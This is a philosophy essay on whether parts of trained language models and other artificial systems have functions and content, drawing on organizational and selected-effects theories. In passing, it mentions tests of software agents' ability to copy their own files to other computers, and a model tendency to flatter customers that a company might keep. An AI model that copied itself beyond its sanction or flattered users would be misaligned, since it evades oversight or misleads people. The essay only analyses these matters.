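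The answer works less well against the frog example. The frog's indication that it can eat matters even while it is hiding from the hawk, because it helps explain why the frog turns towards the fly once the shadow has gone. The indication guides selection without triggering anything, and it can be wrong before the frog has done anything that could fail. Bickhard's case would be stronger if he reserved "representation" for states like this and gave up the claim that bacteria represent.

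## Functions in trained networks

Many language models contain parts that, roughly speaking, copy earlier words. If a story mentions "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" turns up again later, such a part responds to the earlier "Ada" and the word after it, and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. It is natural to say that copying is the part's function. Mossio and colleagues wrote their definition of function with organisms in mind, so applying it here extends their account. They require that a part help maintain an organization (C1), that this organization constrain the processes that produce and maintain the part (C2), and that the system produce distinct parts that help maintain it in different ways (C3). Whether the copying part meets these conditions depends on whether the system is the model in use, the model in training or the company that sells it.

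### The model in use

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions. The copying part shifts the probabilities for the next word, the software picks a word, and the lengthened text becomes the next input. The part's weights stay the same whether it copies the right name or the wrong one, so their persistence, like a rock's, doesn't depend on their effects. C1 therefore fails, because copying helps to produce text but does nothing to maintain the network. C2 and C3 also fail, because the running network doesn't make or repair any of its parts.

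Unlike a rock, the working memory of most computers needs constant maintenance. Each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so a circuit has to keep reading and rewriting it. Weights in such memory are far from equilibrium, as a flame is. But the circuit would rewrite a useless weight, or a long row of zeros, just as reliably. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that the hardware's operations do not depend on what kind of processing is going on, or even on whether there is any.

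The weights count as constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, since they affect how the network turns inputs into outputs and aren't changed by that processing. But in a model with fixed weights, no weight shapes a process that produces or repairs another weight.

The text is a better candidate for self-maintenance. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence. Copying makes another repetition more likely, and each repetition provides more to copy, so the loop can continue until the software cuts it off, much like the howl of a loudspeaker system. The loop depends on the part of the network that does the copying, but the dependence isn't mutual, so C2 still fails. Rubin and colleagues make a similar point about the larger loops that engineers now build around language models, such as memory that carries over between conversations and tools whose results return as new input.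 They argue that information and changes of state recur in these loops, but that the loops do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible.

### The model in training

Training is more promising, because it changes weights according to their effects. If copying lowers the loss, the optimization procedure tends to strengthen the part that copies and then stop changing it. But in the simplest form of training, a weight with no effect on the loss also stays the same, because its gradient is zero. Copying explains why the part formed and why later steps did not remove it, but the part needs no maintenance.

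It does need upkeep under weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Engineers often add this rule because it tends to help a network perform well on new examples. The update becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Suppose $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. A weight with no gradient keeps 99.9 per cent of its value at each step, so it halves in about 693 steps, since $\ln 2/(-\ln 0.999) \approx 693$. After 7,000 steps, less than a thousandth of it is left.

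A weight in the copying part can last only if the gradient offsets weight decay. Let $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and let the weight be 0.5. Decay removes 0.0005 at each step, and a gradient of $-0.05$ puts the same amount back. A negative gradient means that the loss would rise if the weight shrank, which is the case as long as the training texts contain names worth copying. If the engineers switched to texts in which nothing recurred, decay would shrink the copying part's weights toward zero. The copying part is therefore still there after 7,000 steps because it copies, much as a heart is still there after an hour because it pumps.

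Parts of a network can also sustain one another in this way. Copying usually takes two parts, one that marks each word with the word before it and one that uses these marks to find what to copy. In a simplified version, each part has a single weight, $u$ or $v$, and the strength of the copying is $c = uv$. The gradient for $u$ is $v\,dL/dc$, and the gradient for $v$ is $u\,dL/dc$. If either weight is zero, changing the other doesn't affect the loss, so the other decays. The two weights can hold steady above zero only where the benefit of slightly more copying, $-dL/dc$, equals $\lambda$. If copying never brings that much benefit, both weights decay to zero.

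This looks very much like closure, and on Montévil and Mossio's wording it may count as such. During a single training step, $v$ affects how much the procedure restores $u$, and $v$ doesn't change until the step is over. So $v$ is a constraint on the process that maintains $u$, and $u$ is likewise a constraint on the process that maintains $v$.

The optimization procedure, the data and the hardware do the restoring, and the network produces none of them. That doesn't settle the question, because C2 requires only that the organization exert *some* constraints on the part's upkeep. A heart also depends on oxygen and gravity, which the body doesn't produce. The answer depends on how much the system contributes to that upkeep. A body builds the machinery that repairs its heart, whereas $u$ and $v$ only affect the size and direction of a correction that outside machinery makes. It is unclear how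 much contribution is enough, as it was for panic disorder.

A defender of organizational theories could require that whatever restores a part depend on the system. The ribosomes that build a cell's enzymes decay if the cell dies, but the training software would update a useless network just as it would a good one. This rule gives a good reason to exclude the copying part. But like the requirement that a system build its parts from raw materials, it may also exclude parts of viruses, since a host cell's ribosomes don't depend on the virus. The copying part narrowly fails to qualify, but only if the theorist adds a rule that the published definitions lack.

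*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) responds to the suggestion that developers "grow" AI systems instead of building them. It argues that training only changes patterns of weights on existing hardware, whereas an embryo builds itself. This is a real difference. The paper also contrasts an organism's inherent drive to survive with goals that training imposes on an AI system. But natural selection shaped animals' drives without their choosing it, so the contrast has to rest on self-construction rather than on where the goals came from.

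Suppose the theorist accepts that the copying part has a function during training. When engineers freeze the weights, decay and restoration both stop, so the part loses its function even though nothing in it has changed. Engineers usually freeze the weights just before people start using the model.

### Training as selection

Selected-effects theorists can avoid this result if they count training as a kind of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes this approach and holds that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss during training. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues similarly that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. Even after training has stopped, we can therefore explain why a network has a feature by citing what that feature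 did during training.

Butlin relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that several processes can give something a function by stabilizing it because of its effects. These include natural selection, learning from feedback and contributing to the persistence of an organism or system, the last of which is close to the organizational account. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how learning from feedback applies to a language model. In the first stage of training, the feedback is the actual next word in a text. In a later stage, developers may train a second network to predict how people would rate the model's answers, and use those predictions to train the model further. If a part of the model remains after both stages, either stage or both may have stabilized it.

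*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction of lower loss. This difference doesn't seem to matter much. If a plant breeder could choose which mutations occurred, the resulting traits would still exist because of their effects. A more serious difference is that gradient descent works out each change from a single network, so worse rival networks need never exist. Neander's version of the selected-effects account requires ancestors that did better than their competitors, and training provides none.

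Garson's theory requires only rivals that use a common resource, and a network may contain something like this. If two parts could both learn to copy, the first to succeed removes the errors that would have trained the second. It is doubtful whether errors count as a resource, though it was no clearer whether streams use water in Garson's sense. Butlin and Shea don't require rivals. Boorse's leaking hose also persists because of its effects, so to avoid giving it a function, Shea lists the particular processes that create functions instead of counting every case of persistence.

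### A model that earns its keep

All three conditions may hold in a larger system, such as a company that sells access to one language model and spends the money on staff, electricity and new chips. Copying names correctly makes the answers worth paying for, so the part of the model that copies names helps to maintain the company (C1). The company trained the model and loads its weights onto another machine whenever one fails (C2). It also has engineers, salespeople and accountants, who contribute in other ways (C3). If the model kept confusing the people in a story, customers would leave and the company would have to repair or replace it.

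The copying part then has a function for the company. A van has a function for a courier firm in the same way, since its deliveries earn the money for its tyres, so the result doesn't depend on anything special about neural networks. Nor does this function make the network self-maintaining. If "the network" included the servers, the engineers and the customers' payments, it would only be another name for the company.

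A dairy cow's udder has a function for the farm because her milk pays for her feed. If the farm closes and she wanders off into the hills, her heart still has the function of pumping blood for her. The network's copying part, however, has no organizational function left once the company closes and leaves the network's files on a disk.

Even while the company is in business, the part's function depends on facts that have little to do with the network. Suppose the company loses money on every answer and survives on investors' money. Copying names then doesn't help pay for the servers, unless the answers impress investors enough to keep them funding the company. If the company publishes the weights and a student runs them on her laptop, her copy of the part copies names in the same way but doesn't help keep the company in business.

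The company's needs can also conflict with what training rewarded. Suppose somebody's private phone number appeared many times in the training texts, and part of the network learned to recite it. Reciting the number lowered the loss, so reciting it is that part's function on a selected-effects account that treats training as selection. But it is a liability for the company, which may be sued for leaking the number. Conversely, a tendency to flatter customers might have a function for the company because it keeps them subscribed, even if the engineers had tried to train it out. Claims about what a part of a network is for may therefore need to specify a standard, such as what training rewarded or what the company needs.

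Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, use the theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who applied the idea of self-production to societies and minds. They report that some scholars treat technology as a whole as a self-producing system, and that Watson and Romic describe ChatGPT as one of its subsystems. They find such claims more metaphorical than exact, and object that nobody has shown how such a system could apply the distinction between itself and its surroundings to its own operations, which Luhmann requires of any system that makes sense of things.

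This is too much to require for functions. Zönnchen and colleagues' own example, the immune system, distinguishes the body's cells from invaders without observing itself doing so, yet its parts surely have functions. Their simpler observation that a data centre or an operating neural network is "allopoietic" is more relevant. They use the term because others construct the system, it relies on inputs from outside and it cannot reproduce its own components.

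### Functions and agency

Most critics who apply theories of self-maintenance to AI ask whether a language model is an *agent*, something that acts by itself according to its own goals or norms. Butlin notes that a heart can perform its function well or badly without being an agent. An argument that a language model is not an agent therefore doesn't show that its parts have no functions.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not autonomous agents, using conditions that Barandiaran proposed with others in 2009. The individuality condition requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. The normativity condition requires this self-maintenance to set the standards that the system acts by, so that some things are good for it and others bad. The interactional asymmetry condition requires the system to be the source of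 what it does, so a hospital patient isn't acting when a nurse moves him, even if the movement does him good. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions.

On their view, a language model fails the individuality condition because its activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. They add that it is hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the numbers passing through the network, the operations that transform them and the hardware underneath. The model fails the normativity condition because doing the wrong thing doesn't put it at risk of breaking down, and because people supplied the loss function from outside.

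A language model only partly fails the asymmetry condition. It does nothing until it receives a prompt, and its weights then determine the probability of each next word. But its output becomes part of its input, and software that adds memory, planning and tools gives it more influence over what happens next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions increase the model's influence, but think they can't make up for its lack of individuality and norms.

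Their verdict on individuality is right for a model in use but less clear for a model in training. They describe a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, and engineers then train it on the revisions. The model's activity then affects its weights, though the engineers' procedure makes the changes. Their account also allows for individuals that are not metabolisms. A person's habits can form a self-sustaining network with its own norms, because acting on a habit helps to maintain it. Under weight decay, the copying part resembles a habit in this respect, except that using the finished model doesn't strengthen anything.

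Some of their evidence about norms is weaker than it looks. They say that language models don't detect their own mistakes unless someone prompts them to check, but they also report that developers now often build this checking into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps. Their better argument is that the model has nothing at stake, since a model that corrects a sum halfway through an answer would be in no danger if it left the sum wrong.

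Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches the stronger conclusion that artificial "agents" only mimic agency. He argues that organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them a goal that nobody assigned, to go on existing. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when the goal is as general as completing phrases in a language. In his view, an algorithm can therefore act only on behalf of a real agent.

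Jaeger supports this by comparing how computers and cells are built. Engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read them, and these enzymes fold into their working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains, so one cannot take out a program and run it elsewhere. He also argues that algorithms deal only with well-defined data, while organisms have to find out what matters in a world where information is scarce and often misleading.

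Machines can still have functions. Jaeger defines a machine as a mechanism with a purpose imposed by an external agent, as people impose the purpose of cutting grass on a lawnmower. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) follow Nicholson in holding that a user or designer assigns the function of a hammer or a thermostat, while an organism's functions come from its own organization. They warn that this difference alone can't separate every organism from every possible machine. They also distinguish agency from autonomy, in which a system regenerates its own constraints, and from goal-directedness, in which it tends to keep itself viable. On their account, agency also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.

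On Jaeger's view, the copying part can therefore have a function, borrowed from the people who built or use the model. He denies that the model has purposes of its own, and his argument about self-manufacture supports this fairly well. The argument gives much less support to his further claim that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence. A system with only borrowed functions might still perform any task people want done. Whether it can deal with common sense and ambiguity is a question about performance, and Barandiaran and Almendros list several tests of common sense that language models have passed, including some designed to be hard for them.

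Butlin separates function from agency in a different way. He compares AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Training gave both networks features with functions. But DQN's moves change what appears on the screen, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Their training also differs. AlexNet was given the correct label each time, while DQN's training passes credit for later points back to the moves that made them possible, so DQN can learn a move that earns nothing at once but opens the way to a high score. Butlin counts DQN as an agent, but not AlexNet or language models that have learned only to predict the next word. He thinks DQN would remain an agent after engineers froze its weights, because its outputs would still result from the same kind of learning.

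### A twin made by chance

On Butlin's view, a network's status depends on its history. Suppose a random-number generator happens to produce a file identical to the weights of a trained language model. The resulting network contains the same copying part as the original and gives the same answers, but it was never trained.

The organizational account treats the two networks alike. Neither copying part has a function while the networks merely run. If the company installs either network and supports itself with the income from it, that network's copying part acquires a function. On a selected-effects account that counts training as selection, copying is a function of the part in the trained network but not of its counterpart in the twin.

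This is the Swampman problem again. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls it an arguably bad result that Swampman would have no selected functions, and so no content. Whether the twin's states would also lack content is a further question. Butlin thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and he accepts a similar result for a more realistic pair of systems. If engineers train a network by supervised learning to imitate the moves of a game-playing program like DQN, the imitator may behave exactly like the original, but on his view only the original is an agent.

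According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman would not have settled content when first created. If learning can supply what is missing, weight decay suggests how long this takes. Suppose engineers train the twin further, with the same decay as before. After 693 steps, only half of each original random value is left, and training has supplied the rest. After 7,000 steps, less than a thousandth is left. If the copying part still works, it is there because copying lowers the loss, just as Swampman's heart soon survived because it pumped. The copying part now has a function on any account that allows learning from feedback to establish functions.

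Searching for the twin may also give it a history of selection. Suppose an engineer generates random files, tests each one and keeps the file that predicts text best. She keeps it because of its effects, after comparing it with real rivals that did worse. In this respect, her search is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is. A twin has no history of selection only if nobody has tested it.

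The difference in origin is irrelevant to someone who wants to understand or repair the networks. If a memory error disables the copying part in both, the same correction restores it in both. This favours the organizational account over the selected-effects account, but the organizational account treats the two alike partly because, on that account, neither copying part has a function until some larger system depends on it. The causal-role account also treats them alike, but on that account both parts have the function of copying, relative to the network's capacity to predict text. Engineers probably mean function in this sense when they trace how a network works. To call the damaged part broken, they also need a standard, which they can get by comparing the damaged weights with an intact copy of the file.

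## Artificial systems that maintain themselves

On the organizational account, a language model in use has no functions of its own. An artificial system would have its own functions only if it had parts that helped maintain it (C1), it helped make or repair those parts (C2), and it produced distinct parts that contributed to its maintenance in different ways (C3). The systems studied in several lines of research come closer to meeting these conditions than language models do, although most of this research is meant to explain adaptive behaviour or the origin of life, not functions.

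### Simulated agents that can die

Many simulations of adaptive behaviour give an agent a few quantities, such as food and water, to keep within limits chosen by the programmer. An agent that crosses a limit counts as dead. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) quotes Randall Beer, a researcher in this field, who admits that separating an animal's behaviour from the limits on its survival is somewhat artificial but thinks it is acceptable for studying behaviour alone. Such an agent meets none of the three conditions. No part of it needs food, and it dies when its food runs out only because the program ends the run.

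Barandiaran and Egbert wanted the limits to follow from the agent's own metabolism. In their model cell, which Barandiaran later used to define malfunction, a chemical A turns food F into more A, and also breaks down. Two molecules of A and one of F become three of A, and this reaction can run backwards. The concentration of A changes at the rate

$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = \frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2} - \frac{k_b[A]^3}{6} - k_d[A],$$

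where the three terms stand for production, the reverse reaction and breakdown, and $k_f = 1$, $k_b = 0.45$ and $k_d = 1$. If the food level stays at 1.4, the rate is zero when [A] is 0, about 1.76 or about 7.57. A cell that starts above 1.76 settles at 7.57, and a cell that starts below it dwindles to nothing, even though there is food all around it. If the food level stays below about 1.1, every cell eventually dies. Nobody typed these limits into the program, because they follow from the reaction rates.

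Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim. In one version, it keeps going straight while the food level rises and turns in a random direction when the level falls, though it sometimes misreads the change. Of three cells that start at different distances from the richest spot, one dies on the way and two survive, although one of the survivors twice heads away from the food. Swimming can save a cell that would otherwise die. For example, a cell with an [A] of 1.5 will die if it stays where the food level is 1.4. At a level of 2, the highest in another version of the model, a cell needs an [A] of only about 1.09, so this cell will live if it gets there in time.

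The swimming mechanism responds only to food, not to how much A the cell has left. It works because more food is always better for this cell. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a system like this follows its norms "blindly", since its metabolism sets the norms but doesn't affect how it swims.

Within the simulation, A meets C1 and C2 because it promotes its own production. C3 is not met, because A stands for the whole metabolism and the cell makes nothing else. The swimming mechanism helps maintain the supply of A, but it fails C2 even within the simulation because the metabolism neither builds nor repairs it. All of this is only modelled, since the computer contains a number that represents A rather than A itself.

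### Controllers that reorganize themselves

In 1948 the psychiatrist Ross Ashby described the homeostat, a real machine made of four electromagnetic units that he could connect in different ways. When certain quantities left their permitted range, the machine changed its own settings at random until those quantities returned to it. Di Paolo (2006) remarks that we can say such a system has learned only if we treat its settings as fixed in the short run and variable in the long run. Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint depends on a choice of time scale in the same way.

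Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that steer towards lights. Each artificial nerve cell in a robot's controller has a permitted range of activity, and its connections start to change when its activity leaves that range. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to produce robots that could reach one light after another while keeping their nerve cells in range. He then reversed their vision, so that a light on one side affected the robot as if it were on the other. According to *Need is All You Need* (2022), changes in the connections restored the robots' ability to cope. Presumably this worked because evolution had favoured controllers in which reaching lights and staying in range went together. Without that link, the connections might have stopped changing while the robot was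 still far from any light.

*Need is All You Need* reports that its networks, which also regulate themselves, adapt when the correct labels for their inputs change. It criticizes earlier systems for having homeostatic features imposed from the outside in. This is a fair description of Di Paolo's robots. When a robot's nerve cells leave their range, only its connections change, and the robot would continue to exist even if the cells never returned to that range.

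The best candidate for self-maintenance in such a robot is the pattern of connections. A pattern that keeps the nerve cells in range prevents the changes that would replace it. In the simulation, it therefore helps to keep itself in place, which is something like C1. But nothing wears the connections out, so the pattern needs no upkeep, much like a network's weights without weight decay. The robot also doesn't make or repair its sensors, motors or nerve cells, so C2 and C3 fail. Ashby's machine shows that building a physical device doesn't change this result, since its magnets and wires didn't depend on its finding a stable setting.

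### Bodies that can be damaged

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want to build robots for which failure would have consequences. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they complain that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals these are. They propose that an intelligent machine should aim to preserve itself, as organisms do. The robot would have a soft, vulnerable body and monitor its condition. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, explains their idea that a robot able to sense danger to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide it to safety.

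This is a design proposal, so it has no results to assess. Whether such a robot would feel anything is a separate question from whether its parts would have functions, since a plant's roots have functions even if plants feel nothing.

A soft skin with sensors could meet C1 by letting the robot pull away from a sharp edge before the edge reached its motors. C2 requires more than vulnerability, which even a porcelain vase has. Bich observes that damaged artefacts usually stay damaged, whereas an organism constantly has to replace its proteins, which break down even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the robot's skin is made of a material that seals itself when the edges of a cut touch. If the material would do this lying on a shelf, the robot contributes nothing to the repair. But if it seals only because the robot presses the edges together and warms them with its battery, the robot helps to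 maintain the skin and the skin helps to protect the battery. The skin then meets C1 and C2. C3 still fails, because somebody else has to replace the battery, the motors and everything else.

A robot that looks for its charging station acts to stay in operation, but it is not made up of processes that maintain one another. Jaeger, following Moreno and Mossio, draws a similar distinction between the interactive side of being a living agent, acting appropriately in one's surroundings, and the constitutive side, continually producing oneself. When the robot's battery runs out, all its parts are still there, and it will run again once somebody charges it. When Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell has lost enough of its chemical A, no supply of food can bring it back, because too little A is left to use the food. Some living things can also pause. Bich mentions that some bacteria form spores that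 shut down most of their processes, but unlike the robot, these bacteria built themselves and will have to keep repairing themselves once they start growing again.

Researchers also test software agents for abilities relevant to self-replication, such as copying their own files to another computer. Passing such a test would not be enough to meet C2, which concerns what actually produces and maintains a system's parts. Training produced the agent's weights, and a disk preserves them whether or not the agent ever copies them.

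### Chemical compartments

Protocells are simple chemical systems enclosed in compartments, and researchers study them to understand how the first living cells arose. The compartments can form without help from a cell because certain lipids, which are fatty molecules, gather into closed membranes in water. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, objects that most protocell research treats the membrane as a bag for molecules that replicate and evolve. He thinks the central problem is how the membrane and the reactions inside it came to depend on each other.

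Shirt-Ediss models an early stage, in which a protocell contains reactions but cannot make complex molecules such as the lipids in its own membrane. He argues that even these protocells could behave in complicated ways because, unlike living cells, they could not regulate their volume. If a reaction splits one dissolved molecule into two, the contents become more concentrated overall and water flows in through the membrane. The protocell swells, which dilutes everything inside it, so one reaction can slow all the others, even those that share no ingredient with it. For example, if the volume grows by a quarter, every concentration falls by a fifth, and a reaction that needs two molecules to meet runs at 64 per cent of its former rate in each unit of volume.

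In such a protocell, the membrane meets C1 because it helps keep the reactions going by holding their ingredients together. C2 fails because the reactions don't make or repair the membrane, and C3 fails because the protocell doesn't produce any of its structures. Shirt-Ediss also reviews laboratory experiments on self-producing lipid aggregates, which he considers rudimentary attempts at autonomy. If an aggregate speeds up the production of the lipids it consists of, it meets C1 and C2 in real chemistry, not just in a model. It still fails C3 if it produces only one kind of structure, like the catalyst that makes only copies of itself.

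A protocell that made both its membrane and the catalysts inside would meet all three conditions. Shirt-Ediss doubts that researchers can build one by developing a membrane, a metabolism and a set of genetic templates separately and then combining them. A membrane that keeps the templates in, for instance, may also block food. If he is right, an engineer probably can't give a finished machine functions of its own by adding a repair unit, because the other parts would have to be ones the unit could make or mend.

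### A tree of beads and a shell

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) compares Barandiaran and Egbert's cell with two other minimal models of normative behaviour. It sets a more demanding standard than having a function, since differences between better and worse must guide the behaviour as it occurs. A heart can have the function of pumping without detecting any such difference, so a system might fail to meet this standard and still have parts with functions.

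Another model is a thermodynamic system that researchers have built. They put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and apply a high voltage, 26,000 volts in one experiment. As current flows, the beads link up into a branching tree attached to the side of the dish. The tree repairs itself, moves towards sources of charge and changes shape to get round obstacles. The system tends towards states in which it dissipates energy faster, and under these conditions a tree does that. This tendency may be enough to explain why the tree appears to be trying to survive.

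*The Challenge of Normativity* distinguishes variables that only affect the tree from those that the tree also affects. The voltage, the size of the dish and the thickness of the oil only affect the tree, but the tree also changes the pattern of charge on the oil's surface by collecting charge as it sweeps back and forth. The tree is autonomous to the extent that the variables it affects direct the flow of energy towards preserving it. The paper leaves open how far they do. The tree meets the conditions for functions about as well as a Bénard cell does. It carries the current that holds it together (C1), and its present shape influences where the beads go next (C2), but it fails C3 because it is a single structure made of beads that it didn't produce.

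The other model is the autogen, a chemical system proposed by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. It consists of catalysts that help to produce one another and a shell that assembles itself, like the coat of a virus, from a by-product of their reactions. The shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart. If it breaks, they can start reacting again and form a new one. *The Challenge of Normativity* objects that the autogen can only hold itself together and rebuild itself, whereas organisms make many finer adjustments to their circumstances. This is a reasonable objection to the autogen as a model of behaviour, but a chemist who made one would have an artificial system that met C1, C2 and C3, and its shell would have the function of keeping the catalysts together.

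### Simulated decay and real decay

A programmer could easily simulate an autogen, using numbers to represent the catalysts and the shell. Theorists disagree about whether a program could have the kind of closure that gives parts functions, or whether the closed loop must consist of matter and energy.

The best argument that a self-maintaining system has to be material is that a cell's proteins break down regardless of what anybody wants, so its repairs make a real difference to whether it survives. In a simulation, decay is one of the program's instructions. If Barandiaran and Egbert deleted the term $k_d[A]$ from their equation, a cell with any A would settle at about 9.3 at a food level of 1.4, and no cell with a steady supply of food would die. The hardware also keeps the value of [A] in memory whether the simulated cell is alive or dead, as it does with a language model's weights. Jaeger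 makes the related point that an algorithm exists in a computational environment that somebody else provides. Shirt-Ediss's work on water gives another reason for caution, because a simulation omits the swelling of a real compartment unless the programmer includes the equation for it.

The best reply is that a program is also a physical thing. Montévil and Mossio define closure by how constraints and processes depend on one another, and they don't require the constraints to be chemical. Errors do occur in computer memory, for example when radiation flips a stored digit. Suppose a program has four parts: two copies of a routine that corrects errors, a table listing where everything is stored, and a timetable that starts the routines. Each part includes spare digits that make it possible to correct an occasional error. Each routine corrects errors in the other three parts, and neither can work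 without the table and the timetable.

Suppose each part suffers a damaging error once every 1,000 hours on average. Without repairs, the chance that all four parts are still undamaged after 1,000 hours is only about 2 per cent. If the program lasts for years, that is because its parts keep repairing one another. The decay is real, not simulated, and nobody can stop it by deleting a line of code. The parts also contribute in different ways, by correcting errors, locating the parts and starting the repairs. They seem to form a closed set on Montévil and Mossio's version of the theory, which counts repair as well as production.

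Defenders of a material loop can answer that the program does very little of the work of maintaining itself, since it doesn't maintain the processor that runs it or obtain the electricity, whereas a cell builds the machinery that captures its energy. But the published definitions are as unclear here as they were for a network in training about how much work is enough, and a rule that excluded the program would raise the same problem about viruses.

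The argument from decay therefore succeeds against simulations of living things, but not against every program. A simulated cell has only simulated functions, however detailed the simulation is, while the program that corrects its own errors may have real ones. Those functions would be very limited. If somebody stored a language model in the same memory and the routines corrected the model's errors too, the program would maintain the model's parts without depending on them. The table would have a function, but the part of the model that copies names would not, unless the model helped to keep the program running.

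## From missing functions to missing content

If organizational theorists are right that a language model in use has no functions of its own, its internal states may have no content either. Many philosophers think that a state can be true or false of something only if functions set a standard for it. In full, the argument is:

1. A state has content only if some norm of correctness applies to it.
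2. A norm of correctness applies to a state only if the state, or whatever produces or uses it, has a function.
3. Only parts of systems that maintain themselves have functions.
4. Trained networks do not maintain themselves.
5. So the internal states of trained networks have no content of their own.

The conclusion needs the qualifier "of their own" because a part of a network can have a function for something else, such as the company that sells access to the network. A state might also have content for the engineers who inspect it, just as a pin on a map stands for a town because people use it to mark one. The argument concerns content that doesn't depend on anyone reading the state. Premise 4 is true of ordinary language models in use, even if it is false of networks in training or programs that repair themselves, so the dispute is mainly about the other three premises.

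### Who accepts the conclusion

Bickhard's theory implies the step from missing functions to missing content. On his view, a state gets content by indicating to a self-maintaining system what the system can do next. He holds that codes, including computer codes, have only derived content.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reach a similar conclusion about computation in general. Their main subject is consciousness, but their argument depends on what makes a representation correct. They take from Bickhard the idea that a representation is correct if acting on it helps keep the system far from equilibrium, and from Rosen the idea that an organism's own activity makes and repairs the components that do its producing. They think computation can provide neither, because whether a physical process counts as a computation, and which one, depends on an observer's description.

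For example, suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes "or", because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

This is correct about labels, but what a network does doesn't depend on them. Some voltages make "Lovelace" more probable as the next word, whatever anyone calls them. Kanai raises an objection of this kind. Bishop and Nasuto reply that somebody still has to decide which kinds of causal organization matter, and that two systems could share a causal organization even if only one had a metabolism. The first point applies equally to metabolism, since somebody has to pick out that kind too. The second assumes that metabolism makes the difference, so the case still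 rests on something like premise 3.

Rosen's and Bickhard's theories are also less compatible than the paper suggests. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that the closure Rosen described is all or nothing, so nobody can reach it by gradually adding parts to a mechanism. Bickhard describes a graded hierarchy of self-maintaining systems, with the candle flame at the simple end. A flame doesn't make its own wick, so it isn't closed in Rosen's sense, but Bickhard holds that processes in it serve functions. If norms begin with systems as simple as flames, a machine could have them without Rosen's closure, but if norms require closure, Bickhard's derivation starts from systems that have none.

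### Functions without self-maintenance

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, rejects premise 3. He wants to explain why psychologists and neuroscientists can explain behaviour better by treating inner states as representations. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and concentrates on simpler ones, such as those that guide a hand to a cup. He calls the outcomes that a system is supposed to achieve its task functions. An output F is a task function of a system S if

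- S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant conditions, and
- either somebody designed S to produce F, or F is a "stabilized function" of S.

F is a stabilized function if at least one of three processes has systematically stabilized its production:

- F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
- F contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it.
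- S is an organism, and F contributed directly to S's persistence.

An inner state then gets its content from a correlation or shared structure that helps explain how the system performs its task functions.

All three processes have usually contributed when a mountain chickadee flies back to food it has hidden, but they don't always occur together. A rat may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres in its brain, although this helps neither the rat nor its offspring to survive. Some male spiders approach mates that will eat them, because selection has favoured mating even when it kills the male. An output can therefore acquire a function by contributing to an organism's persistence, but it can also acquire one in other ways.

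An organizational theorist could point out that the rat and the spider still maintain themselves in other ways. But Shea requires a system to be an organism only when the function comes from persistence, so a machine that learns can have functions too.

Shea describes a toy machine that runs along a line and stops at a charging point. One internal quantity, $r$, tracks the machine's position, and another, $t$, specifies where to stop. The difference $\delta = t - r$ controls the wheels, and the machine stops when $\delta$ reaches zero. In one version, $t$ changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a charger, and then stays fixed. Reaching the charger is now a task function that the machine has acquired by learning. Suppose the charger is 10 metres along the line and a fault adds 2 to $r$. The machine stops at 8 metres and runs out of power, because $r$ misrepresented its position.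 The misrepresentation explains the failure even though the machine never makes or repairs any of its parts.

Training a language model seems to be learning in this sense. On Shea's account, a near miss can make success more likely next time, and gradient descent relies on near misses. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.25, the update usually raises that probability a little, even though the model would probably have chosen another word. The resulting functions depend on what happened in training, so they remain when engineers freeze the weights.

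An organizational theorist can object that training has no standard of its own. Engineers choose the loss, and if they reversed the sign of the update, the same procedure would make the network worse at predicting text. Predicting badly might then be the network's task function. Shea can accept this, because he treats functions and contents as descriptive categories. The rat's lever pressing is no better for the rat than bad predictions would be for the network, and he holds that we can explain such a learned habit by what reinforced it without explaining why that was reinforcing.

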